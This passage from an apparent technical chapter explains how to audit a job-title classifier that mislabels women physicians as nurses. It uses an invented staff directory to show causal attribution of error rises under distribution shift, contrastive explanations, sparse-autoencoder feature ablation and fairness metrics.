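weight = odds that the person is from the new data, given text, job and gender / the same odds, given only job and gender

Suppose a phrase about patient care appears in the biographies of all the women physicians labelled "nurse" and no other women physicians. That is 20 biographies in the old directory and 150 in the new one. If a woman physician's biography contains the phrase, the odds that it comes from the new directory are 150 to 20, or 7.5. For all women physicians' biographies, the odds are 500 to 200, or 2.5. The weight is 7.5 / 2.5 = 3, so the 20 old errors count as 60. The same calculation for men turns 12 errors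 into 36, which brings the total to the 96 in the table. To account for both changes together, the auditor multiplies the two weights.

Real biographies differ in far more than one phrase, and estimated weights can be very noisy. Zhang and colleagues measured the problem in a simulation with two changes whose true shares were −0.064 and 0.169. The typical error in the estimate of the larger share was about 0.18 with 1,000 examples, slightly more than the share itself, and about 0.04 with 50,000.

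### How well the method works on real data

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on hospital records. They trained a model on intensive care patients in the US Midwest to predict who would die, then applied it to patients in the South. Its predictions were worse there, and its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of the rise, or 29.5%, to the difference in patients' ages.

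The researchers had partly created that difference by making patients under 63 five times as likely as older ones to enter the training data. The result shows that the method can detect a known change, but the correct share for age is unknown. Adding older patients to the training data cut the loss of performance by 36.6%, which supports the finding that age mattered. The exact figure of 29.5% is less reliable because the method had only 250 patients from the South.

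The researchers tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits, where they knew what had caused the errors. They changed how often the colour matched the correct label, and the method attributed the whole fall in an ordinary classifier's accuracy to that change. When they instead gave the method a list of separate distributions, such as the overall mix of colours, its answers were not meaningful, because the overall mix had not changed. Similarly, an auditor who tracks only the overall share of women on staff would miss women replacing men as physicians while the same number of men replace women as nurses.

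### Testing which parts of the data changed

An auditor may first want to know which distributions changed at all. Schrouff and colleagues start with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For each variable, they run a conditional independence test, which checks whether its distribution differs between two settings among cases with the same direct causes. For the staff directory, with arrows from gender to job and from both to the text, there are three tests:

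1. Gender: has the share of women changed?
2. Job: has the share of nurses changed among women or among men?
3. Text: have the texts changed among people of the same job and gender?

The second and third tests use weights so that one change isn't mistaken for another. If only the gender mix changes, the share of physicians labelled "nurse" rises from 4% to 7%, which could be mistaken for the effect of a change in wording. Weighting women and men equally removes the effect of the mix, so the rate is 6% in both periods. If the wording changes as well, the weighted rate rises from 6% to 18%.

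Schrouff and colleagues checked their method by comparing random samples of the same data, where any difference it found would be a false alarm. For the skin conditions they tested, 2% to 8.5% of comparisons produced a false alarm, close to the intended 5%.

They then applied it to two medical models whose fairness had changed in a new setting. The first was the skin-condition classifier from US clinics that they tested on cases from Colombia. An answer counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. By that measure, the largest gap in accuracy between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. The tests confirmed that the patients' ages, their conditions and the images differed between the two settings. Three of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed even after the researchers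 adjusted for age, sex and condition.

The second model predicted which intensive care patients would stay more than three days. The researchers trained it on 17,641 patients from general units at a Boston hospital and applied it to 10,442 from the hospital's heart units. The accuracy gap between women and men grew from about 1 point to 2.7 points. The researchers' tests showed that the two sets of patients differed in age and sex, in five of 30 types of earlier illness, and in treatments. After adjusting for the causes shown in the graph, they found no clear difference in laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or in how often patients stayed more than three days (p = 0.18).

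Those last two results do not prove that nothing changed. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the test on length of stay may have been too weak to detect a difference. They also suspect that the reason for admission, which was missing from their data, influenced all the other variables.

In both applications, several parts of the data had changed together, which Schrouff and colleagues call a compound shift. Two medical examples cannot show how common such shifts are for occupation classifiers, but a hospital merger could cause one by bringing in new staff, new job titles and a new website template in the same week.

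### From a changed distribution to a cause

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) look only for changes that led to errors. They test whether a model's accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount in any sizeable group, and which variables could explain the fall. They applied this to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When the model moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% overall but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the patients.

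The tests pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, differences in the patients' recorded characteristics no longer caused a significant fall in accuracy in any group.

A fault in data processing can look like a change in the people, which can make reweighting inaccurate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests reweighting on a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. The goal was to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cancellations found. When users really became less active, reweighting gave an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that the score had not changed. When a simulated software fault recorded half of the users as inactive,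 reweighting had an error of 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change.

In the staff directory, a new template and a broken step for deleting pronouns would both count as a wording shift, but they need different repairs. The auditor can tell them apart by comparing the original biographies with the versions that reach the classifier.

### Assumptions behind the shares

Zhang and colleagues' method needs a correct causal graph with every variable observed. In one of their examples, a model's error rises by the same amount whether X causes Y or Y causes X, but the correct explanation for the rise depends on the direction of causation. Data alone usually cannot show that direction. For biographies, it is reasonable to assume that a person's job shapes the text. An auditor who assumed the reverse would mistake a hospital's hiring of more nurses for a change in how it writes biographies.

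Even two reasonable descriptions can divide the errors differently. The calculation above treats the gender mix within each job as one distribution. If the arrows run from gender to job instead, the same change in staff becomes two changes. The share of women in the directory rises from 38% to 68%, and the share of each gender working as nurses also changes. This description attributes about 27 of the 136 extra errors to the share of women, 23 to the jobs held by each gender and 86 to the wording.

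The old and new data must also overlap. If no old biography resembles those written with the new template, reweighting the old data cannot make it represent them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore compares old and new data only where both are reasonably common, and puts errors on rare or entirely new kinds of input in a separate category. For text, these comparisons again rely on a summary, which may leave out the words that matter.

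True labels from both periods are necessary, and people must assign them in the same way. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied a model that outlines lesions in brain scans, using 53 patients and seven annotators. When they tested it against a different annotator's outlines, the change in annotation accounted for an average loss of 7.4% on the main measure (standard deviation 8.9%). If a new team codes the second sample of biographies, some of the apparent rise in errors may come from the coders.

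Without true labels, an auditor can still attribute the rise in "nurse" labels to particular changes in the inputs, but only for correct and incorrect labels combined. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes changes in a model's average prediction to shifts in the size of subgroups. The result might show that most of the extra labels came from an increase in women whose biographies mention patient care, but not whether those women are nurses.

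Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* that averaging over orders gives the wrong shares when the causes have only one possible order, because the average includes orders that could not have happened. If the directory's gender mix had to change before its wording, then by their reasoning the gender mix would account for 24 errors and the wording for 112, instead of 48 and 88. If either could have changed first, the average is easier to defend because it favours neither change.

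These shares don't show who is responsible. The change in gender mix is assigned 48 of the extra errors, although hiring women physicians was not a mistake. The classifier's share is zero because the same classifier is used in all four combinations. But if it had mislabelled women and men physicians equally often, the change in gender mix would have added no errors.

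## Which words or internal features did the model rely on?

Suppose a classifier labels Helen Marsh "nurse" after reading the biography on her clinic's website. To explain that label, an auditor has to ask why the classifier chose "nurse" rather than "physician". Shapley values that divide a rise in errors between changes in the staff and changes in the wording do not explain individual labels.

If the classifier adds up evidence from words, a short sum shows how much each part of a biography contributed. The table uses the naive Bayes formula with the word counts from Bias in Bios. It also uses two invented assumptions. The first, as before, is that "cares for patients after surgery" doubles the odds of "nurse", and the second is that the rest of Marsh's biography multiplies those odds by 0.8. Positive numbers favour "nurse" and negative ones favour "physician".

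| Part of the calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nurses are less common than physicians in the training data | −0.77 |
| "She" | +0.61 |
| "Cares for patients after surgery" | +0.69 |
| The rest of the biography | −0.22 |
| Total | +0.31 |

The total is above zero, so the label is "nurse". Deleting either "she" or the phrase about patients would make the total negative and change the label to "physician". The error therefore needed both, and an auditor who stopped after finding one would have an incomplete explanation.

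### Contrastive explanations

Neural networks do not give each word a fixed weight, so the auditor needs another way to score words. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) propose explaining why a model chose one label, the "fact", instead of a particular alternative, the "foil". The explanation leaves out evidence that supports both labels equally. For Marsh, "nurse" is the fact and "physician" is the foil.

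The method uses the last step of the network:

1. The network turns the biography into a list of numbers, h.
2. Each job has its own list of weights, w, and its score is w · h (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results).
3. The difference between the two scores is u · h, where u = w_nurse − w_physician.
4. Only the part of h that points along u affects the choice between these two jobs, so the method keeps that part and discards the rest.

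To test a word, the auditor hides it behind a mask and runs the classifier again. Let p be a label's probability with the full text and q its probability with the word masked. The word's contrastive score is:

p_nurse / (p_nurse + p_physician) − q_nurse / (q_nurse + q_physician)

The next table shows invented results for a classifier with 28 jobs.

| Text | "Nurse" | "Physician" | Other jobs | "Nurse" as a share of the two |
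|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography | 48% | 32% | 20% | 60% |
| "She" masked | 30% | 45% | 25% | 40% |
| "Patients" masked | 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% |

Masking either "she" or "patients" lowers the probability of "nurse" by 18 percentage points, so an ordinary explanation would rank the two words equally. The contrastive scores are 0.20 for "she" and zero for "patients". "Patients" indicates that Marsh works in medicine, but only "she" affects the choice between the two medical jobs.

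The choice of foil can determine whether an auditor finds a shortcut. Jacovi and colleagues studied a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such models often predict "follows" when the two sentences share most of their words. Removing the information about shared words lowered the contrastive measure for "follows" by 0.433 when the foil was "neither", but by only 0.006 when it was "contradicts". Similarly, "she" might strongly affect the choice between "nurse" and "physician" but have little effect on the choice between "nurse" and "dietitian", another job held mostly by women.

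### Do people and models pick the same words?

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared models' explanations with people's. They trained three kinds of language model, each in three sizes, on biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. For each of 100 biographies, three people marked the words that explained the correct job. In one version of the task, they explained why the person was described as, say, a surgeon, and in the other, why the person was described as a surgeon rather than a physician.

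The contrastive question led people to mark about four words per biography instead of eight. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" for the ordinary question but not for the contrastive one, presumably because physicians have medical degrees too. Otherwise the two sets of answers were similar. Agreement between them ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 depending on the job, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who answered the same question agreed with one another about as much.

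Agreement was lowest for physicians and highest for dentists. Every dentist's biography in the sample contained the word "dental", and every surgeon's contained "surgery". But only 59% of the nurses' biographies contained "nursing", and only half of the physicians' contained "medical" or "medicine", which are weak clues anyway. The best model also did worse on physicians, with an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for dentists. Biographies like Marsh's are therefore the easiest to mislabel and the hardest to explain.

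The models' contrastive and ordinary explanations matched the words people marked about equally well, with a difference of at most 0.06 across all five jobs. Contrastive explanations may still help an auditor, because the study tested whether explanations resemble people's, not whether they find the cause of an error. People always explained the correct job, so there is no human explanation of a wrong "nurse" label to compare with. The comparison also kept only as many of the model's top words as people had marked. If people marked four words and "she" ranked fifth for the model, the comparison would leave out "she".

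Eberle and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which resemble a person's, from faithful ones, which identify what the model used. An auditor looking for gender bias needs a faithful explanation, even if it looks unreasonable. A plausible explanation also doesn't imply that the model is fair. Brandl and colleagues (2023) trained models on biographies of people in medical jobs, using some methods meant to reduce bias and others meant to produce human-like explanations. Fairness and explanation quality were largely unrelated, and the bias-reduction methods did not always make the models fairer.

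### Splitting internal activity into features

A network can treat "she", "husband" and a woman's first name as roughly the same signal of gender, but a list of highlighted words would not show this. Single neurons do not help much either, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these mixed signals. It rewrites the model's internal activity x, a list of numbers, as a sum of "features":

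x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_n v_n

Each v is a fixed direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active in the current text, and b is a constant. Training minimises the error in reconstructing x plus a penalty on the total size of the f values. The penalty keeps most features at zero, so each active one is more likely to represent something a person can name.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Each autoencoder turns 512 numbers from inside the model into 32,768 possible features. In the residual stream, the main path between the model's layers, roughly 50 to 110 features are active at a time. One feature responds to female-related words in women's biographies and makes "husband" and "née" more likely as the next word. Another responds to "RN" and "nurse".

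Volunteers rated how easy the features and neurons were to interpret on a scale from 0 to 100. The features that mattered most for classifying biographies averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the most important neurons. The volunteers came from an online group of machine learning researchers, so a typical auditor might find the features harder to interpret.

### Switching off the gender features

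Marks and colleagues used these features both to explain a biased classifier and to repair it. They call the method SHIFT, and tested it on professors and nurses from Bias in Bios:

1. They trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's internal activity, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the job perfectly in this data.
2. They estimated how much the classifier's error would grow if each feature were set to zero, and kept the 67 most influential features.
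3. They read the texts that activated each feature most and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the job, many because they tracked gendered pronouns or names.
4. They set those 55 features to zero.
5. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with the features still switched off.

They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "label follows gender" is how often the classifier labelled a man "professor" or a woman "nurse", whatever the person's job. A perfect classifier would score 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

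| Classifier | Correct job | Label follows gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons switched off instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are the same size, we can also use these figures to estimate how many female professors the classifier mistook for nurses. Before the repair, it must have labelled about 99% of male professors and female nurses correctly, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses, so it mislabelled about three-quarters of female professors as nurses. After SHIFT without retraining, accuracy was 76% for either female professors or male nurses and about 93% for the other group. The share of female professors labelled "nurse" therefore fell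 to either 24% or 7%, but we can't tell which from the totals.

SHIFT is attractive as a repair because it needs no labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. Marks and colleagues also tried using such examples to choose which 55 features to switch off. Average accuracy was the same as with SHIFT, at 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was lower, at 62.9%, so in this test human judgement was a better way to choose features than the extra labels.

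A score near 50% in the gender column means that the labels no longer follow gender. The model may still have some information about gender, which could affect its labels for other jobs.

### More specialised autoencoders and larger models

An autoencoder trained on general web text may have no feature for something that matters in biographies. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) therefore trained the Pythia-70M autoencoders further on about 8 million tokens of text resembling five sample biographies. Worst-group accuracy rose from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining the classifier, but only from 89.0% to 89.5% with retraining.

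Some of the larger gain may come from how the features were chosen. Muhamed and colleagues used labels from balanced data to choose which features to switch off, but their figures for the ordinary autoencoders are identical to those Marks's team obtained by choosing features through human judgement. Cutting the ordinary autoencoders to an eighth of their size gave a clearer result. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6% and recovered to 78.8% after the specialised training, which suggests that missing features can seriously weaken the repair.

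*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It compared SHIFT with a new method, CircuitLasso, which finds influential features by fitting a regression that predicts the job from all the features and sets most of their weights to zero. It also tested a much simpler classifier whose only inputs are scores for how closely a biography relates to 20 chosen words, such as "clinic" and "tenure". The table gives worst-group accuracy.

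| Method | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso and retraining | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Classifier limited to 20 chosen words | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.7% | 90.5% |

Switching off features was not enough to repair these models, and much of the improvement came from retraining. After SHIFT, the 2B model's labels followed gender only 51.6% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy was 43.7%. If Yin and colleagues calculated the gender figure as in the original study, accuracy was about 44% for one of the two groups that broke the stereotype (female professors and male nurses) and 99% for the other. SHIFT had probably biased the classifier towards one of the two jobs. If that job was "nurse", the classifier would still have falsely labelled more than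 half of the female professors as nurses, despite its almost perfect gender score. Retraining can correct this bias by moving the cut-off between the jobs.

CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed. On the 9B model, it took 107 seconds to find the features, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent interpreting them. But the classifier limited to 20 words matched CircuitLasso's worst-group accuracy on that model. For two jobs with such different vocabularies, a developer may not need to look inside the model.

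### Scoring the repair automatically

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a benchmark for autoencoders. The score is the share of the possible improvement that switching off features achieves:

score = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

Each A is an accuracy on balanced data. "Ablated" means with the features switched off, "biased" means before the repair, and "oracle" means a classifier trained directly on balanced data. The original SHIFT result gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Worst-group accuracy would give 0.76, so the usual score can overstate how much a repair helps the group with the lowest accuracy.

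The benchmark replaces the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rates how closely each feature relates to gender or to a job. On 60 examples the researchers had labelled, Claude's agreement with them beyond chance was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. The researchers considered this good enough for a benchmark but found that Claude tended to miss features related to a concept, so an auditor who relied on its ratings could leave some gender features switched on.

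A classifier trained on biased data does not always rely mainly on gender. When Karvonen and colleagues trained one on the 2B Gemma model with male professors and female nurses, it got 86% of jobs right on balanced data, and its labels followed gender 64% of the time. In the 2026 study, a classifier trained with the same model and jobs got 69.6% right and followed gender 79.5% of the time. Karvonen's team found that training settings made a large difference, and that the classifier hardly used gender when it was trained with large batches of examples. The auditor therefore has to examine the deployed classifier, since another one built on the same language model may have learned different cues.

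Automated scores can also be far lower than the original result. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) switched off 20 features in Pythia-70M and got scores between 0.021 and 0.066 for professors and nurses. Their best approach combined eight autoencoders, each trained on the activity the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. Its scores were lower for three other pairs: 0.045 for surgeons and psychologists, 0.029 for attorneys and teachers, and 0.013 for architects and journalists.

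Several differences could explain the gap from 0.86. Marks's team switched off 55 hand-picked features across many parts of the model. Gadgil's team ranked features automatically, worked in a single layer, and used autoencoders trained on far less data. The low scores show that an autoencoder does not guarantee a useful repair.

### From an explanation to a cause

A word or feature with a high score is only a possible cause, so the auditor still has to test it. Masking is one such test, but it can miss a cause when others have the same effect. If a biography contains "she" twice and "her" once, masking any one of these words may change nothing because the other two still reveal the person's gender. Swapping all the pronouns at once avoids this problem for pronouns, but it leaves other clues such as "husband". Duplicate features cause the same problem inside the model. Gadgil and colleagues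 suggest that this is why simply pooling eight similar autoencoders worked badly, since switching off 20 gender features may have left near-copies active.

Naming the features takes judgement, and some have no clear name. A feature that responds to "midwife" can indicate both gender and work, as the word itself can. Two auditors might also start from different lists, because autoencoders trained in the same way from different random starting points learn partly different features. In the large single autoencoders that Gadgil's team trained, the average similarity between a feature and its closest match in another run was only 0.20 to 0.37, where 1 means identical. In the original study, the autoencoders also failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity, so no feature represents that part.

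The tests on professors and nurses are also easier than a real audit. The two jobs share little vocabulary, so turning off the gender features still leaves plenty of evidence about the work. Physicians and nurses share much more, and none of the SHIFT studies described here tested that pair. Perfect confounding makes the starting classifier very unfair, but it also makes the gender features influential and therefore easy to find. In an ordinary classifier, gender's influence may be weaker and spread over more features. With 28 jobs, there are 378 pairs to contrast, and a feature irrelevant to one pair may be essential to another.

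Even so, an auditor could use the method on a directory whose errors have risen. The model is fixed, so its features stay the same and only their activity changes. In the invented directory where the composition and wording shifts happen together, the classifier labels 150 women physicians "nurse". Suppose that switching off the gender features returns 120 of them to "physician", while 165 of the 171 correctly labelled women nurses keep their label. That would be good evidence that those 120 errors depended on gender, though gender might not be their only cause. As with Helen Marsh, removing the new template's phrase about patient care might also have corrected many of them.

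## When is a rise in "nurse" labels harmful?

A rise in "nurse" labels is harmful if some of the added labels are wrong and people lose something because of them. An auditor can check this by asking three questions in order:

1. Are the added labels wrong? If they all go to real nurses, the rise is harmless and the auditor can stop.
2. Do the errors follow gender? If the classifier mislabels women and men physicians equally often, it has an accuracy problem. If it mislabels women more often, it also has a fairness problem.
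3. Does the label's use cost the person anything? The same error can lose someone a job offer in one system and have almost no effect in another.

In the invented staff directory, doubling the number of nurses adds 187 "nurse" labels, all correct. This rise is harmless and the auditor can stop investigating it, but the classifier still mislabels the same 32 physicians as before.

When women rise from 200 to 500 of the 800 physicians, the classifier assigns only 24 more "nurse" labels, but all 24 are wrong. It now labels 56 physicians "nurse", and 50 of them (89%) are women, although women make up 62.5% of the physicians. Because the classifier makes this error more often for women than for men, the auditor has to find out what the labels are used for.

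### The same error in three systems

Suppose three organisations use the directory's labels. A recruiter contacts everyone labelled "physician", a statistics agency publishes the number of women physicians, and a job site shows people vacancies in their labelled occupation.

| Change to the directory | Women physicians | Found by the recruiter | Women counted as physicians in the statistics | Women physicians shown nursing vacancies |
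|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 180 | 189 | 20 |
| Composition shift | 500 | 450 | 459 | 50 |
| Wording shift | 200 | 140 | 149 | 60 |
| Prevalence shift | 200 | 180 | 198 | 20 |

In the recruiter's search, every woman the classifier misses loses a chance at a job, and she will probably never know. The composition shift raises the number of missed women from 20 to 50, so it is harmful here even though the total number of "nurse" labels barely changes.

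In the agency's statistics, errors in opposite directions offset each other. Before the prevalence shift, the agency counts 20 women physicians as nurses and 9 women nurses as physicians, so its figure for women physicians is 11 too low. Afterwards the counts are 20 and 18, and the figure is only 2 too low, although no physician's label has improved. The agency can also use error rates from a hand-coded sample to correct its totals without correcting anyone's individual label.

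Uncorrected statistics can still mislead people. After the wording shift, the published number of women physicians would fall from 189 to 149, and a health ministry might conclude that women were leaving medicine. Hiding a real rise would also be harmful. Hospitals and governments needed to know about the surge in nurses' injury and illness cases in 2020.

On the job site, the harm depends on the design. A physician labelled "nurse" sees the wrong vacancies on every visit and may not realise that better ones exist. If the site shows her the label and lets her change it, she can correct the error in a minute.

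Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, distinguish two kinds of harm from errors like these. Allocational harm means that someone gets fewer opportunities, as in the recruiter's search. Representational harm means that members of a group become invisible in their own occupation, as in the uncorrected statistics. They also mention Twitter complaints that Google's search results labelled famous women scientists as teachers but their male peers correctly. These complaints are anecdotes about a deployed system and don't show whether the errors had become more common.

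### Why changes in staff leave error rates alone

Auditors often summarise unfairness as a single gap between women and men, and the choice of gap matters when the inputs change. Equalised odds compares the two groups' error rates among people with the same true job, while demographic parity compares how often each group receives a label, regardless of true job.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that these two criteria behave differently for a fixed classifier. Their result assumes that texts by or about people of the same job and gender keep the same distribution, while the share of each gender in each job may change. Here is the proof for equalised odds:

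1. Let R be the set of all texts that the classifier labels "nurse". The model is fixed, so R is fixed.
2. For people of job y and gender a, the rate of "nurse" labels is the probability that their text falls in R: P(Ŷ = nurse | Y = y, A = a) = P(X ∈ R | Y = y, A = a).
3. The right-hand side depends only on R and on P(X | Y, A). Neither has changed, so the rate has not changed.
4. Equalised odds compares these rates between women and men. Any gap therefore stays exactly the same size.

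For demographic parity, let π be the share of a gender who are nurses, t the share of those nurses labelled "nurse", and f the share of that gender's physicians labelled "nurse". Then:

1. The share of that gender labelled "nurse" is π × t + (1 − π) × f, which equals f + π × (t − f).
2. By the first proof, t and f are fixed. If π changes by Δ, the share labelled "nurse" changes by Δ × (t − f).
3. With w for women and m for men, the parity gap therefore changes by Δ_w × (t_w − f_w) − Δ_m × (t_m − f_m).

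The gap stays the same only if the two products are equal. This happens if t equals f for both genders, which makes the classifier useless, or if the two changes happen to balance. In the staff directory, t − f is 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men, so if the share of nurses among women rose by 10 percentage points, the share among men would have to rise by 10.9 points to keep the gap the same.

Asiaee and Aryan's formula shows that parity can drift even when the share of nurses changes in the same proportion for both groups, contrary to their own remark. If nurses went from 10% to 20% of women and from 5% to 10% of men, the directory classifier's parity gap would widen by 4.6 points.

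The proof covers the prevalence shift and the composition shift. When more women become physicians, nurses fall from 47% to 26% of the women in the directory and rise from 3% to 6% of the men. The wording shift breaks the assumption because it changes the texts themselves.

In a test on synthetic data, the gap in error rates stayed at about 0.03 however large the shift was, while the parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. Asiaee and Aryan built their assumption into the data, so the test confirms the algebra but does not show how often real changes meet the assumption.

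An operator can use the same kind of reasoning to set a limit in advance. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, show that if a gap can grow only so fast as the data change, a limit on the change gives a limit on the gap:

new gap ≤ old gap + sum over groups of (fastest growth × largest change)

If the share of nurses in the directory can change by at most 10 points for each gender, the parity gap can grow by at most 8.5 + 7.8 = 16.3 points. Chen and colleagues show that a classifier trained to predict income from a state's 2014 US census data could have a larger parity gap and lower accuracy when reused in 2018.

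### What the gaps miss

The next table applies both criteria to the staff directory. The parity gap is the share of women labelled "nurse" minus the share of men.

| Change to the directory | Women labelled "nurse" | Men labelled "nurse" | Parity gap | Physician TPR gap | Women physicians labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 4.5% | 46 points | −8 points | 20 |
| Composition shift | 32.5% | 6.9% | 26 points | −8 points | 50 |
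| Wording shift | 60.8% | 8.4% | 52 points | −24 points | 60 |
| Prevalence shift | 64.6% | 6.9% | 58 points | −8 points | 20 |

The parity gap is largest in the harmless case and smallest in a case that more than doubles the number of mislabelled women. It is a poor measure of harm because it counts correct and incorrect labels alike. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap of 44 points in the original directory, where 47% of the women and 3% of the men are nurses.

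Forcing the gap to zero would be harmful. If the classifier still gave out 219 "nurse" labels, it would have to give about 136 of them to men and 83 to women. Only 20 of the men are nurses, so it would label at least 116 male physicians as nurses and miss at least 97 of the 180 women nurses.

Asiaee and Aryan found a similar conflict on their synthetic data. Giving each group its own cut-off after the shift reduced the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, but accuracy fell by about 2% and the gap in error rates grew from 0.029 to about 0.15. Demographic parity makes more sense when the label is itself a benefit, such as a place on a shortlist, than when it is a statement of fact about someone's job.

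The parity gap has one use for an operator watching the total. Taturyan and colleagues prove that it equals the most a label's overall share can change as the population's gender mix varies, if each gender's jobs and texts stay the same. In the original directory, 4.5% of people would be labelled "nurse" if everyone were a man and 50.3% if everyone were a woman. The operator can tell from this 46-point gap that hiring more women will raise the total, but not whether the extra labels will be right.

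The TPR gap does better, because it triples under the wording shift and does not change under the harmless prevalence shift. But it also stays at 8 points under the composition shift, as the proof shows it must, while the number of women physicians labelled "nurse" rises from 20 to 50.

In that case, each woman physician's risk of getting the wrong label is still 10%, but the number missing from the recruiter's search has risen from 20 to 50. An organisation that accepted the error when it affected 20 people may not want to accept it when it affects 50. An audit should therefore report the number of people affected as well as the gap.

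A third common measure, the gap in the label's precision between women and men, also misleadingly improves after the composition shift. In the original directory, 90% of the women labelled "nurse" are nurses, compared with 57% of the men. After the shift, the figures are 77% and 73%. The gap shrinks from 32 points to 5, partly because the label has become less reliable for women and partly because there are fewer male physicians to mislabel.

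### Harm as a rise in average error

Statisticians who monitor deployed models have a different definition of harm, which does not mention groups. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the model's risk, meaning its average error or another chosen loss, by more than a tolerance set in advance:

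risk on new data > risk on old data + tolerance

Every other shift is benign, and the monitor should ignore it. In one of their examples, a class falls from 70% to 30% of cases while the model still separates the two classes well. An alarm there would waste money on retraining or delay the work. They also argue that operators should care whether a shift is harmful rather than what type it is.

The true risks are unknown, so the test raises an alarm only when a lower limit on the new risk exceeds an upper limit on the old risk plus the tolerance. The limits allow for continuous checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, however long the monitor runs. Zhang and colleagues use the same definition for their monitor that combines a few true labels with many automatic ones.

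In the staff directory, the classifier initially mislabels 4.5% of people. The error rate is 6.9% after the composition shift, 10.9% after the wording shift and 4.8% after the prevalence shift. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the composition and wording shifts count as harmful under the definition and the prevalence shift as benign, which is sensible in all three cases. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the wording shift counts as harmful. The right tolerance depends on the consequences of an error, so it can't be determined from the statistics.

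Average error also doesn't show who is misclassified. In the earlier example, where the scrubbing step fails, the number of physicians wrongly labelled "nurse" falls from 40 to 32, but the number of women among them doubles from 10 to 20. The shift is benign if risk is measured by the total number of these false labels, but harmful by any definition that compares women with men.

An operator can close much of this gap by running the same test on women physicians alone, since Podkopaev and Ramdas's test works with any loss that has fixed upper and lower limits. But the test needs many people. The simplest margin of error for the old risk is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of people checked and δ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. For 200 women and a δ of 2.5%, this margin is 9.6 percentage points. If their error rate tripled from 10% to 30%, the upper limit on the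 old rate would be 19.6%. With another 200 women, the lower limit on the new rate would be at most about 20.4%, so the test would raise no alarm if the operator tolerated a rise of even 1 point. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter limits that account for how much the losses vary.

### Which errors are unfair?

People who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about whether the classifier should use gender as evidence. The argument for using it is accuracy. In the earlier example based on the Bias in Bios counts, using gender as well as a phrase about patient care cut the mistakes from 1,232 to 771. If every mistake is equally bad, the rule that uses gender is better, even though it mislabels all 658 women physicians. This argument is strongest when the labels are used for a statistics table, because nobody acts on an individual label.

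Changing inputs weaken this argument, because base rates improve accuracy only while they are up to date, and a fixed classifier keeps the ones it learned in training. Suppose those match the original directory, which has 180 women nurses and 200 women physicians. The odds that a woman there is a nurse rather than a physician are 0.9. After the composition shift, there are 180 women nurses and 500 women physicians, so the odds fall to 0.36.

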